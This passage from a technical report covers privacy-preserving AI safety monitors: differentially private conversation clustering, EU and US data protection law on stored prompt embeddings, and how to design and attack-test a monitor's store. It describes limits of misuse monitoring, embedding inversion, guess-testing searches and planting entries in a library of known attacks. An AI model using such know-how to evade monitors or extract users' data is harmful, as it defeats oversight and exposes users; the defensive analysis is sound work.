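A minimum size can fail to protect privacy even without planted conversations. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a report on a cluster of 100 conversations lists 70% as low frustration and 29% as medium, and hides the last category because it is too small. Readers can still deduce that one conversation showed high frustration. Differential privacy prevents such exact deductions by adding random noise to the results.

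Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, present a Google system that works much like Clio but adds noise in three places:

- **Cluster centres.** A private version of k-means releases centres that depend only slightly on any one conversation.
- **Cluster sizes.** The program adds noise to each size, then drops clusters whose noisy size is too small.
- **Keyword counts.** A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The program adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent keywords in each cluster.

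The model that writes the summary receives only these keywords, so nothing it writes can weaken the guarantee, whatever instructions a user has hidden in a conversation.

Urania's privacy protections make its summaries less detailed. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics in an ordinary Clio-like system's summaries also appeared in Urania's. The epsilon totals below include all three kinds of noise and the keyword list.

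| Total epsilon | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at an epsilon of 17 to 300 at an epsilon of 5. The descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the ordinary system put the question in a cluster about Russian language support, while Urania put it in one labeled "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

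Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania whose keyword list consisted of the possible diseases, which is the worst case. At an epsilon of 25, only 15% to 51% of the attacker's answers were correct, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the summary. At an epsilon of 50, 58% to 100% were correct. Both epsilon values are too high to give a meaningful guarantee, so these results do not show how well the attack would work against a well-protected system.

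With enough data, a much stronger guarantee is possible. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images. They reported roughly 800 clusters with a total epsilon of at most 0.04, so including or leaving out any one conversation changes the probability of any result by no more than about 4%. Random sampling probably accounts for much of the low epsilon, since an outsider cannot tell whether a given conversation was in the data. The clusters were about common activities such as turning photos into cartoons, and the team excluded any with fewer than 50 conversations.

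The guarantee covers each conversation separately, so for a user with 100 conversations in the data, the limit rises from 0.04 to as much as 4.

Newer systems try to keep more detail. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the analysts' questions, sorts each conversation into categories that would answer them, and releases an artificial table with nearly the same statistics as the real data. On questions about WildChat, a model using SHIP's table was right 53% to 63% of the time, compared with 6% to 7% using Urania's summaries. The comparison favours SHIP because it was built to answer such questions, while Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. A security team looking for misuse that nobody has described yet would not know which questions to give SHIP. *CALLIOPE* (2026) uses no embeddings, so there are no vectors to steal. Instead, a model proposes topics from the most common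 keywords and assigns each conversation to one.

### Why noise on counts costs less

Suppose 500 of a million conversations involve a new scam. If the service counts them exactly and then adds noise to the total, an epsilon of 1 requires a typical error of only about 1.4, because one conversation can change the count by at most one.

If the service instead randomises each conversation's yes-or-no answer before storing it, with an epsilon of 1 it records the wrong answer 27% of the time. The errors partly cancel out, but the estimated total is still typically off by about 960, which is too much to detect the scam. This error grows with the square root of the number of conversations, while the error from adding noise to the total stays the same.

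Averages of embeddings work similarly. Adding one vector of length 1 to a sum moves the sum by at most 1, however many others it contains. With the formula for Gaussian noise used earlier, an epsilon of 1 and 768 dimensions, the noise on the sum has a length of about 134. Dividing by the number of vectors *n* to get the average leaves noise of length

134 / *n*.

The noise has length 0.013 for a cluster of 10,000 conversations, which hardly moves the centre. In a cluster of 150 its length is 0.9, nearly that of an embedding, which helps explain why small clusters disappear. Protecting a single stored embedding to the same standard required noise of length 270.

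The saving requires somebody to hold the exact data until the noise is added. The guarantee covers only the published report, so it does not protect the original vectors from theft. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google production system that reduces this risk with secure hardware. Users' devices encrypt their data so that only approved programs inside the hardware can decrypt it. A language model there sorts the data into categories, and only noisy totals leave the hardware. Outsiders can check which programs have access, but the system does not yet prevent leaks through things such as timing or the length of encrypted messages.

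### What group reports cannot do

Group reports are unreliable for measuring how common a type of misuse is. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that the descriptions tend to overstate problems. For example, correct legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice". A report that finds no misuse is also weak evidence that none occurred, because harmful behaviour could escape detection, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge.

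A group report also cannot identify the account behind one rare, severe case. If a single person asks for help making a nerve agent, k-means will probably put the conversation in a large cluster about chemistry, whose summary will not mention it. If the conversation forms its own small cluster, the report leaves it out because the cluster is below the minimum size. Raising the minimum, as Anthropic plans to do for research, would also hide larger operations.

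Better clustering would not reveal a single dangerous conversation under differential privacy, because the report must look almost the same whether or not any one conversation is in the data. The noise added to meet this requirement hides a poisoner's conversation as well as a chemistry student's. Anthropic finds offenders with Clio only by removing some of its privacy protections and linking the results to accounts, and even then Tamkin and colleagues do not consider it useful for catching a single case of extreme misuse. Catching one requires a monitor that checks every conversation, such as Anthropic's probe for weapons requests, and a way to trace an alarm to an account.

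## How data protection law treats stored embeddings

If a safety monitor can trace a stored embedding to a user's account, the embedding is almost certainly personal data under EU law, and the user has rights over it. The law is less clear about embeddings stored without an account number or sent to another company. As of early December 2026, no EU court or data protection authority appears to have decided whether an embedding kept without its text is personal data, so designers have to reason from the general test for personal data and from decisions about similar data.

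### The legal test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person".

Prompts usually relate to the people who write them. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that opinions are by nature closely linked to whoever expresses them. An embedding of a prompt probably relates to its writer too, although nobody can read it directly. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, accepts in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that revealing the link may take extra processing. Public consultation on the draft closed on 30 October.

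Whether a person is identifiable from an embedding depends on the means that the service or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use, given the cost, time and available technology. The embedding can count as anonymous if the risk of identification is insignificant, even if it is not zero. Identification does not require a name. The EDPB considers a person identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others and treat them differently, as a monitor does whenever it suspends an account.

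Recovering a prompt does not always identify its writer. An attacker who reconstructs "How long do I boil an egg?" word for word learns nothing about who wrote it. In a request for a sick note, recovering only the name and employer is enough to identify someone. Recovery rates show whether an attacker can read the prompts, but how the law treats the stored embeddings also depends on what people wrote.

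The operator is unlikely to succeed in arguing that identifying people from stored embeddings would cost too much. A university group used five graphics cards to build an inverter, which reconstructs text from embeddings, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make identification cheaper. The EDPB also cautions against arguing that nobody would have a motive to identify people.

### Singling out, linkage and inference

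Since 2014, EU regulators have asked three questions about supposedly anonymous data: whether someone can single out one person's record, link it to other records about that person, or infer something about them. The 2026 draft keeps revised versions of these questions. If the answer to all three is no, the data is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it. Otherwise, a closer check is needed of whether anyone could really identify the person.

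No authority has applied the questions to prompt vectors, so these answers are a reasoned estimate.

| Stored record | Singling out | Linkage | Inference | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector with account number | Yes, by the number | Yes, to account data and other prompts | Yes, about the account holder | Personal |
| Vector without account number | Usually unique, but this may identify nobody | Sometimes, by subject and style | Yes, if the prompt or outside knowledge points to a person | Depends on the prompt; a large store is probably personal |
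| Shared fingerprint | Usually unique | Yes, to similar prompts | Guess testing works; nobody has tested reconstruction | Personal for a sender that keeps the source log; uncertain for the partner |

The account number settles the first case, even if it is a random code.

Without the number, a vector's uniqueness does little to show that it identifies a person. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) describes the draft's example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, but the survey can still be anonymous because nothing connects a set to a person. Similarly, the vector of a recipe question can be unique without being connected to the person who asked it.

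Linkage is harder to dismiss, because a provider that strips account numbers from old vectors still has recent conversations from known users and could match the two, as Pham and colleagues did. Many matches on general chatbot traffic would be wrong, however. The EDPB asks for enough confidence to treat people differently but gives no percentage, so it is unclear whether such matches would count.

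An inference counts against the operator only if it concerns a particular person and depends on that person's data. The draft guidelines suggest testing this by removing the person's record and drawing the inference again. Suppose an attacker knows that Marta used an assistant one afternoon and estimates from the store a 90% chance that she asked about epilepsy. If the estimate drops to 2% without her vector, the store revealed something about her. If it stays the same, the attacker was relying on general knowledge.

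The attacker must also know which inferences to trust. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone correctly infers one employee's salary but cannot tell whose it is, so the inference does not count. An attacker with an inverter can tell which reconstructions to trust by embedding each one and comparing the result with the stolen vector.

The EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everybody in it, so a few correct reconstructions are enough to stop a whole store from counting as anonymous. If some vectors encode names, the GDPR covers the entire store unless the operator handles those vectors separately. An operator that has deleted the text can't easily find those vectors, so it is safer to treat every vector as personal data.

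One counterargument comes from a 2024 discussion paper in which Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, because training breaks texts into fragments that no longer refer to anyone. But the paper dealt with the weights of a model trained on enormous numbers of texts, while a stored embedding comes from one prompt.

The EDPB took a stricter view in its Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024, treating a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. It also looks for documented tests against attacks such as inversion and membership inference. This standard would probably be harder to meet for a store of prompt embeddings than for a model, since each vector corresponds to a single text.

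### Personal for the sender but not for the recipient

*EDPS v SRB* arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on possible compensation. It sent 1,104 comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, with a random code in place of each author's identity. Only the Board could connect the codes to people. Some commenters complained that the Board had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

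Data like this is pseudonymised, meaning it can be attributed to a person only with additional information that is kept separately. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions, argued that such data is personal for everyone as long as the additional information exists. The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed, finding that the comments were personal data for the Board but might not be for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors by other means, such as cross-checking with other data.

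The Board still lost on the complaint itself. When a company collects people's data, it must disclose who will receive it, and the Court assessed that duty from the Board's perspective. By the same reasoning, a privacy notice should mention a partner that receives prompt vectors, even if the partner cannot identify anyone.

A partner with the same encoder is in a different position from Deloitte, because replacing account numbers with random codes does not stop it from inverting vectors, testing guesses or comparing the vectors with its own customers' prompts. If a prompt contains a name, or the same person uses both services, these methods may be the kind of cross-checking the Court had in mind. Where nobody can rule out that a recipient has the means to identify people, the data is personal both during the transfer and when the recipient uses it.

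The EDPB would give limited weight to the partner's contractual promise never to invert the vectors, because it does not treat a contract as a legal prohibition and accepts contractual terms only as an addition to technical measures. The partner's lack of skills would not help either, since it could hire someone who has them. A fingerprint gives the sender a better argument than a full vector does, if the sender removes names before embedding and tests whether the text can be reconstructed.

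A vendor that hosts a vector database cannot rely on the *EDPS v SRB* argument. It stores vectors on a customer's instructions, which makes it a processor, and the EDPB judges whether the data is personal from the customer's perspective. If the customer can identify the users, the vectors are also personal data for the vendor, even though the vendor sees only numbers.

### Rules still under discussion

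The judgment contradicted part of the regulators' own draft guidance, which the EDPB adopted in January 2025 (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025, *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*). The draft treated pseudonymised data as personal even when someone else held the additional information needed to identify people. Eight months later, the Court rejected that position as a general rule. The draft's practical advice still applies. A service should define whom it wants to keep from identifying users, and keep the identifying information away from them. A monitoring service can do this by storing the vectors separately from the table that connects codes to accounts. The vectors remain personal data for the service, but a thief who takes only the vectors or only the table learns less than one who takes both.

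The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would change the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying anyone. PPC Land reports that it would stay non-personal for that organisation even if a later recipient had such means. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in February 2026 that this went beyond the judgment. The change would mostly help companies that hold vectors without the associated user accounts, and would do little for the service that collected the prompts.

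The member states have not adopted the Commission's definition. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position they agreed in October 2026 keeps the existing wording and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. Turki (2026), writing on 17 November in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, still described the GDPR changes as planned. The current definition applies until the institutions agree.

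### What the operator must do

An operator that stores personal data needs a legal basis. For safety monitoring, the most likely basis is legitimate interest, which requires the operator to need the data and to weigh its interest against those of users. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 lists better threat detection as an example of such an interest. The operator must still show that it needs the embeddings, which is hard to do if storing only a misuse score would serve the same purpose.

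The GDPR forbids processing data about health, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment against Meta under which a dataset that mixes sensitive and other data counts as sensitive if nobody can separate the two. A store that holds a vector for every prompt will contain many from prompts about illness. Text logs raise the same problem, and converting them to embeddings does not remove it.

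A company that collected prompts to answer them must check whether it may use them for the separate purpose of security, and then whether it may reuse the security vectors to train a new product. The closest regulatory text on this is the DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from Germany's data protection authorities on systems that retrieve documents for a language model. It advises operators to check whether embedding a text still serves the original purpose, because the embedding makes the text searchable by meaning. The guidance covers databases that keep text alongside the vectors, so it does not settle the legal status of vectors stored without text.

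The DSK also expects operators to honour access and deletion rights in a vector database that contains personal data. Access is difficult to provide because the Court of Justice held in 2023 that people are entitled to a faithful and intelligible copy of their data, and a list of 1,536 numbers is not intelligible. If the service has deleted the prompt, it might have to invert the vector to explain what it holds. No authority appears to have decided whether the law requires this.

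If a service stores vectors without account numbers, the GDPR does not require it to collect more data just to find out whose they are. But a user can supply the missing information by sending the service the prompt she typed, which it can embed and compare with the stored vectors. This works for a long personal message, but a match for a common question shows only that somebody asked it.

If someone steals personal data, the service must normally notify the authority within 72 hours, unless the theft is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell users if the risk is high. It may not have to tell them if the data was strongly encrypted and the thief doesn't have the key, but an embedding gives no comparable protection against a thief who has the encoder. If a service considered its vectors anonymous because its encoder was secret, and a thief takes the encoder too, the vectors may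 no longer be anonymous, and the EDPB expects the service to reassess whether it has to notify anyone.

The Commission's Omnibus proposal would require notifying authorities only about high-risk breaches and extend the deadline to 96 hours. The member states' position also includes a new approach to incident reporting, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

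### Deleting the prompt but keeping the vector

Users can demand deletion on several grounds, for example when the service no longer needs the data or has no lawful basis for keeping it. The service normally has a month to respond.

If a stored embedding is personal data, deleting only the text it was made from does not fulfil a deletion request. Suppose a user asks an assistant, "Can the Gdynia shipyard dismiss me for having epilepsy?", and later requests deletion. The service erases the question and the answer, but its monitor keeps the question's embedding with her account number. Three months later, an employee embeds the same question, finds a stored embedding with a similarity of 1.000, and sees from the account number who asked about epilepsy. No court has ruled on such a case.

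Removing the account number instead may not be enough either, because the vector may still encode the user's workplace and illness. The service may also be unable to find the vector without the number. Before erasing the prompt's text, it could embed the text again and delete every matching vector, but this would also delete the vectors of other people who asked exactly the same thing. Giving each prompt and its vector the same random identifier avoids this problem.

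The DSK considers deletion from a vector database straightforward, because each entry has its own address and ordinary retention periods can apply to it. But one prompt may have several vectors, including those for its chunks and for the whole conversation, and some may be stored in a file of training examples or with a hosting vendor. Some databases also hide a deleted entry at first and remove its vector only when they next reorganise the index. If the service has shared the vector, it must tell the recipients about the deletion unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

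The right to deletion has limits. A service may keep data that it needs for a legal claim or to comply with a law, and it may have good reason to keep the vector of a prompt that led to a ban. It has much less reason to keep the vectors of millions of harmless prompts in case they are useful in a future search.

### Health and state privacy law in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers most healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that process data for them, so it rarely applies to a consumer chatbot. A hospital can treat patient data as de-identified if it removes eighteen types of identifier or if an expert finds that the risk of identification is very small. Deleting the name stored beside an embedding would not be enough if the embedding was made from a note containing the name.

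Some state laws are broader. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 protects health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning, so it could cover a diagnosis predicted from an embedding. Since 2025, California's privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed files and AI systems that can output it. Embeddings seem to fit that description, but the law does not mention them and no court appears to have ruled on them.

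Under the EDPB's approach in the EU, a partner's promise not to invert embeddings can only support technical protection, but in California such a promise is part of the legal test for de-identified data. A company there can treat data as de-identified if nobody can reasonably link it to a consumer, the company publicly commits not to re-identify it, and its contracts require recipients to do the same.

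## Designing and testing a monitor that protects privacy

A designer should first decide what the service will need to look up later, then keep the least revealing record that allows this. Designers who start by choosing the technology tend to store a vector for every prompt, because vectors support almost any later use. The designer should then work out how many innocent people's prompts the store will hold, restrict access to the store, and test it by attacking it.

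### What the service needs to do later

A service can block a harmful prompt on arrival without storing its content. It can keep only the monitor's score, which lets staff notice if the alarm rate suddenly changes. To retrain the monitor, engineers can often replace stored vectors with synthetic prompts, which Anthropic used for its weapons probe, or with prompts from testers who agreed to this use.

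Searching old logs requires storing more data. If the team only wants to know who has used attacks it already recognises, the monitor can compare each prompt with a library of known attacks as it arrives and store the label of the closest match, such as "hidden instructions in a document, variant 14". To find earlier uses of an attack that nobody recognised at the time, the team needs the old prompts or their vectors. Before agreeing to keep these, the designer should ask how often such searches have led to action and how far back they went. If no useful search has gone back more than two weeks, there is little reason to keep a year of prompts.

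A program that looks for new patterns needs many conversations at once, but only while it groups them. The service can embed short descriptions of the day's conversations, cluster them overnight, save the counts and delete the vectors. Written summaries of the groups need more care, since the CLIOPATRA attack extracted information about illnesses from some of them.

A service can often warn others by sharing a rewritten example that contains no user data. Services may need fingerprints like BinaryShield's only for automatic warnings, and nobody has yet tested those fingerprints against inversion.

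### Choosing the record

The table runs roughly from the least revealing record to the most revealing.

| Record | What it is enough for | What a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse score | Blocking, tracking alarm rates | Who triggered an alarm, if account numbers are attached |
| Label of the nearest known attack | Finding earlier uses of known attacks | Roughly what a flagged prompt was about |
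| Group count | Tracking trends | Little about any one person, if the groups are large and the counts noisy |
| Fingerprint | Automatic warnings to other services | Whether someone sent a guessed prompt, and perhaps some of the text |
| Full vector | Finding attacks that nobody recognised at the time | Much of a short prompt, the subject of a long one |
| Text under strict access | Human review, appeals, legal claims and any later search | Everything, if the thief also has the key |

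A designer should move down the table only when a specific task requires it. One service may need several kinds of record, such as a score for every prompt and the text of the few that reviewers will read. Activations for every token should be treated like text, because an attacker can often recover the whole prompt from them.

Even the smallest records can be sensitive. For example, a self-harm score of 0.97 beside an account number is health information. It would be a mistake to store a prompt's similarity to every attack in the library instead of only the label of the nearest attack, because enough exact scores reveal the prompt's embedding.

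### How many innocent people are in the store

A hypothetical service receives 10 million prompts a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is abusive. Its classifier catches 99% of the abusive prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones.

- Of the 1,000 abusive prompts, it flags 990.
- Of the 9,999,000 innocent prompts, it flags 99,990.

If the service keeps every flagged prompt, it adds 100,980 records a day, 99% of them from innocent users. Catching every abusive prompt would add only ten more, so the number of stored records depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate.

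A second check can remove most of the innocent prompts before the service stores anything. Suppose a slower, more accurate model examines each flagged prompt and confirms the flag on 95% of the abusive ones and 2% of the innocent ones. The service then stores about 940 abusive and 2,000 innocent prompts a day.

| What the service stores | Records per day | Innocent share | Total with a 30-day limit | Total after a year without a limit |
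|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt | 10,000,000 | 99.99% | 300 million | 3.65 billion |
| Prompts that the first check flags | 100,980 | 99% | 3.0 million | 36.9 million |
| Prompts that both checks flag | 2,940 | 68% | 88,200 | 1.07 million |

The assumed 2% may be optimistic, because the innocent prompts that reach the second check are the ones that most resemble abuse. But the total is plausible, since Anthropic's two filters for weapons requests together flagged 0.05% of queries, which would be 5,000 a day here.

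The benefit is easier to see for a single user. Someone who sends ten innocent prompts a day sends 300 in 30 days. If false alarms were independent, the chance that at least one of those prompts is in the store would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

with one check and 1 − 0.9998³⁰⁰ ≈ 6% with two. In reality, false alarms would fall more heavily on people such as nurses and security researchers, and many others would never trigger one. But a store described as holding "only flagged prompts" could still cover most of the service's regular users.

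The second check misses about 50 abusive prompts a day that the first one caught. The service can still block everything the first check flags and use the second check only to decide what to keep. The second check also makes human review practical. At one minute per record, reviewing 2,940 records takes 49 hours of work a day, while reviewing 100,980 would take nearly 1,700.

The 30-day limit also means the team cannot search for an attack that took place two months ago. A sensible exception is to keep prompts longer if a reviewer has confirmed that they are abusive. That would add at most about 343,000 records a year, few of them from innocent users.

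Even the smallest store in the table is large enough to attack. If it stores vectors, it will hold more than 26,000 of them by the end of the ninth day, about as many as the mini-vec2vec attack used.

### When encrypted text is safer than vectors

Teams that treat vectors as harmless may leave them unencrypted, copy them into test systems and give a vendor access. Encrypted text is safer than vectors handled this way, though many teams would consider vectors the more cautious choice. A thief who copies unencrypted vectors can start inverting them the same day, but encrypted text without the key reveals little more than the length and time of each prompt.

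Keeping both the text and its vector can be even worse. IBM warns developers that if they encrypt a text but leave its vector readable, an attacker can recover the content from the vector. Encrypting the vectors too gives them less protection than it gives text, because a normal search system keeps vectors readable in memory while it runs. Encrypted text can stay locked until an investigator has a reason to open it, and the key system can log every use of the key.

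A service can still search encrypted text by meaning. When it discovers a new attack, it decrypts the stored prompts inside a restricted system, embeds them, finds the matches and deletes the vectors. If prompts average 100 tokens, embedding the 88,200 records in the example takes about 9 million tokens, which would have cost less than a dollar at OpenAI's 2023 prices. Searching all 300 million prompts from the past month would have cost about $3,000. The service can run an open encoder on its own machines so the text doesn't go to another company. It can also switch to a better encoder at any time, which it could not do with stored vectors.

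The disadvantage of storing text is that an employee who gets access to it can read it, while inverting vectors takes effort and often loses the details of long prompts. The service should therefore require a second person to approve each decryption and limit it to the records the investigation needs. A monitor that must search all recent traffic every few minutes would need to keep vectors, because repeatedly decrypting and embedding the text would be too slow and expensive. Those vectors should have the same access rules and retention period as the text.

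### Access, keys and deletion

**Account data.** The monitor should give each record a random identifier, and the table linking identifiers to accounts should be kept in a separate system run by other staff. A reviewer who confirms abuse can then request the account behind that one record. Timestamps should be no more precise than the task requires. If the assistant in the earlier warehouse example had stored only dates, the employer would have had to consider about 1,700 vectors instead of a dozen. Records can still be linked by subject or style when account data is stored separately, so separation works best with a short retention period.

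**Encoder queries.** If the service runs a private encoder, it should count and limit the queries to it. The limit has to be low, and staff have to investigate unusual use. At 1,000 queries a day, an attacker would need nearly 14 years to collect the five million pairs of texts and embeddings that Morris and colleagues used to train an inverter, but only a day to collect the 1,000 pairs that the ALGEN attack needed. An attacker can measure Gaussian noise with only about ten queries. The service could block that measurement by returning the same noisy vector each time a text is repeated, but Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead assume the usual noise level of 0.01. None of these measures help if the encoder is public or on sale.

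Each service should encrypt its records with its own key, so that a break-in at one does not expose the others. Using a new key every day also makes the 30-day limit easier to enforce, because destroying a key after 30 days makes every copy of that day's records unreadable, including copies in forgotten backups. The service must store the keys apart from the database and its backups.

**Deletion.** Every chunk vector and training example should carry the same random identifier as the prompt it came from, so that the operator can find them all when handling a deletion request. SecureFlag's *Understanding GenAI Data Security Risks* (2026), a security training company's summary of guidance from the OWASP community, warns that many data governance processes track only the original record, not the embeddings made from it.

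These controls must also cover the monitor's own logs. SecureFlag notes that logging systems often have weaker access controls than the systems they watch. Its guidance describes an incident in which engineers turned on detailed logging to investigate an unstable AI agent and captured login tokens, system prompts and customer data. Flaws in database software can also let people bypass these controls. *CVE-2026-26190*, a security notice from Croatia's computer emergency team (CERT.hr), describes a flaw in the vector database Milvus rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Older versions left the database's full programming interface open on a management port without a password, so anyone who could reach the port could change data and manage credentials. Versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 fixed the flaw.

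### OWASP's guidance on vectors

OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used security guidance, lists vector and embedding weaknesses among its ten main risks for applications built on language models. The entry moved from eighth place in the 2025 edition to ninth in August 2026. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from the training company HackerDNA, the new ranking gave a community vote 75% of the weight and data on real incidents 25%. The rank is therefore weak evidence of the risk to a particular store, especially since inverting stolen vectors may leave no incident to report.

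*向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language guide to OWASP's 2026 entry, explains that OWASP treats the vector layer as a security boundary. The risks include inversion, tests of whether a text is in the store, leaks between customers who share a database, and planted entries that manipulate search results. OWASP recommends applying access rules inside the search, so that it covers only records the user is allowed to see.

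Many systems instead search all records and then remove the results the user isn't allowed to see. Suppose an investigator who is allowed to see only one customer's records asks for the ten closest matches to a prompt and gets three. The investigator can deduce that the other seven belong to other customers. Response times and similarity scores can reveal similar information. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced with OWASP, notes that such leaks can occur even when every user has to log in.

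Eric showed the benefit and the limit of this rule with three invented refund policies. Without a filter, a search on behalf of customer Alpha ranked customer Beta's policy first, with a similarity of 0.80, above Alpha's own at 0.72. Filtering inside the search removed Beta's policy. But when he added a false policy to Alpha's records, it scored 0.78 and outranked the real one despite the filter. A reviewer should therefore approve each entry in a safety monitor's library of known attacks. Otherwise an attacker could get ordinary-looking text into the library and cause false alarms for everyone who writes something similar.

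The earlier edition, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, recommends separate partitions for different groups of users and detailed search logs that nobody can alter. Search logs matter because someone can use the monitor's own search tool to test guesses about what is stored. FINOS's *Information Leaked to Vector Store*, part of a framework for financial companies, gives the example of someone who embeds "Company A to acquire Company B" and checks whether a store contains anything close to it. The search log also needs protection, since an analyst's query can be as sensitive as the records. The log can identify matching prompts by their identifiers, so that a permanent log does not preserve text that the service has to delete.

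### Building a privacy test

Access controls limit who can reach the records, and a privacy test measures what an attacker could learn from them. Testers should export the records as the monitor stores them, including every field and chunk vector, because testing only a newly computed embedding could miss a leak from other data stored with it.

The test prompts should match the service's traffic in subject, language and length. Staff or consenting testers can write them, and the team can insert invented names, addresses, illnesses, staff numbers and random passwords. These invented details must not appear in the attacker's training data. Some prompts should come in pairs that differ in only one detail, such as the name of a drug, to show whether the attacker recovers that detail or only the general meaning.

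The number of prompts matters most when the attack seems to fail. If an attacker recovers none of 1,000 planted secrets, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In a store with 88,200 secrets, that would be up to about 260. Higher rates also have sampling error. The 47.4% rate that Elaasar and Lopes measured on 800 health-related instructions has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. That margin doesn't include variation between training runs, so a service should train each attack several times.

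Testers playing the attacker should know the encoder, the defence and all its settings, but not the secret keys. They should train their inverters on protected vectors. If the defence adds noise, they should first try to remove it, as DAEI does. They should also try several kinds of attack, including a search-based one and a simple network that only predicts which words are present, because a defence may stop one kind but not another. In a separate run, they should have 1,000 real text-vector pairs, to represent an employee or a thief who found a debugging file.

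As a control, testers should also give the attacker vectors that belong to other prompts. This shows how much the inverter gets right without information from the correct vector. If the correct vectors give no better results, the defence has worked against that attack.

**Text recovery.** The team should report exact match, token F1 and BLEU, but give most weight to the share of planted names and secrets that the attacker recovers, because general similarity scores can be high even when few texts are recovered exactly. Elaasar and Lopes also used BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts in context. Scores were above 87 out of 100 for every kind of ordinary prose with all three encoders, although exact match ranged from 8% to 47%.

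Next, the attackers train classifiers to predict sensitive facts, such as whether a prompt mentions an illness, and compare the classifiers' accuracy with guessing. To test whether a stored record can confirm a guess about a prompt's details, they write 999 variants of each prompt with a different name or drug. They then check how often the original is closest to the stored record, which would happen 0.1% of the time by chance. If the store holds several prompts per person, they should also test whether they can link prompts from the same person.

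**Detection.** The team has to compare the monitor before and after the defence at the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise a defence can appear to preserve detection while the monitor flags far more innocent prompts. For each test, the team adjusts the threshold until the monitor flags, say, 1% of innocent prompts, then measures the share of abusive prompts it catches. In the example service, a drop from 99% to 93% would mean 60 more missed prompts a day. Overall accuracy can't replace this comparison because so few prompts are abusive. Measuring very low false-alarm rates requires large samples. At a rate of 0.02%, the team would need about 500,000 innocent prompts to observe 100 false alarms.

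If the service stores vectors only for later searches, the testers should measure how well those searches work instead, for example by counting how many reworded attacks a search finds for a fixed number of false matches.

### Reading the results

This table shows how a team might report a test of Gaussian noise. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Wrong vectors (control) | No defence | Noise, attacker unaware of it | Noise, adaptive attacker |
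|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0% | 41% | 1% | 14% |
| BLEU (0 to 100) | 4 | 72 | 11 | 46 |
| Planted names recovered | 0.2% | 63% | 6% | 38% |
| Random passwords recovered | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Illness mentioned or not (guessing gives 50%) | 50% | 94% | 90% | 93% |
| True version closest among 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Abuse caught at 1% false alarms | – | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The last column shows that a team should not approve this defence. If one in twenty of the 88,200 stored prompts contained a name, an adaptive attacker could recover about 1,700 names. The attacker could also tell which prompts mention an illness almost as well as without the defence. A team that tested only the unaware attacker would probably miss these risks and approve the defence, because BLEU fell from 72 to 11 and detection barely changed. The service should choose a less revealing record, or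 protect these vectors as strictly as text.

The team should decide how much leakage is acceptable before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the defence achieves. It could require that the attacker recover no more planted names than in the control, within the margin of error. A full vector that is still useful for search will probably fail this test. The team would then have to justify keeping the vector despite the risk, which is better than assuming there is none.

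Some results suggest that the test itself is faulty.

| Result | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The attack does poorly on unprotected vectors | The inverter is badly trained or suits texts of another length |
| Token F1 is lower than in the control | The inverter failed to learn from the protected vectors |
| The control recovers planted passwords | Test prompts got into the training data |
| A correct guess does not match an unprotected vector | The testers used another encoder version or prepared the text differently |
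| A tiny change to the vectors stops the attack completely | The attacker did not adapt to the defence |
| Detection is identical to the last decimal place | The classifier may still be using the original vectors |

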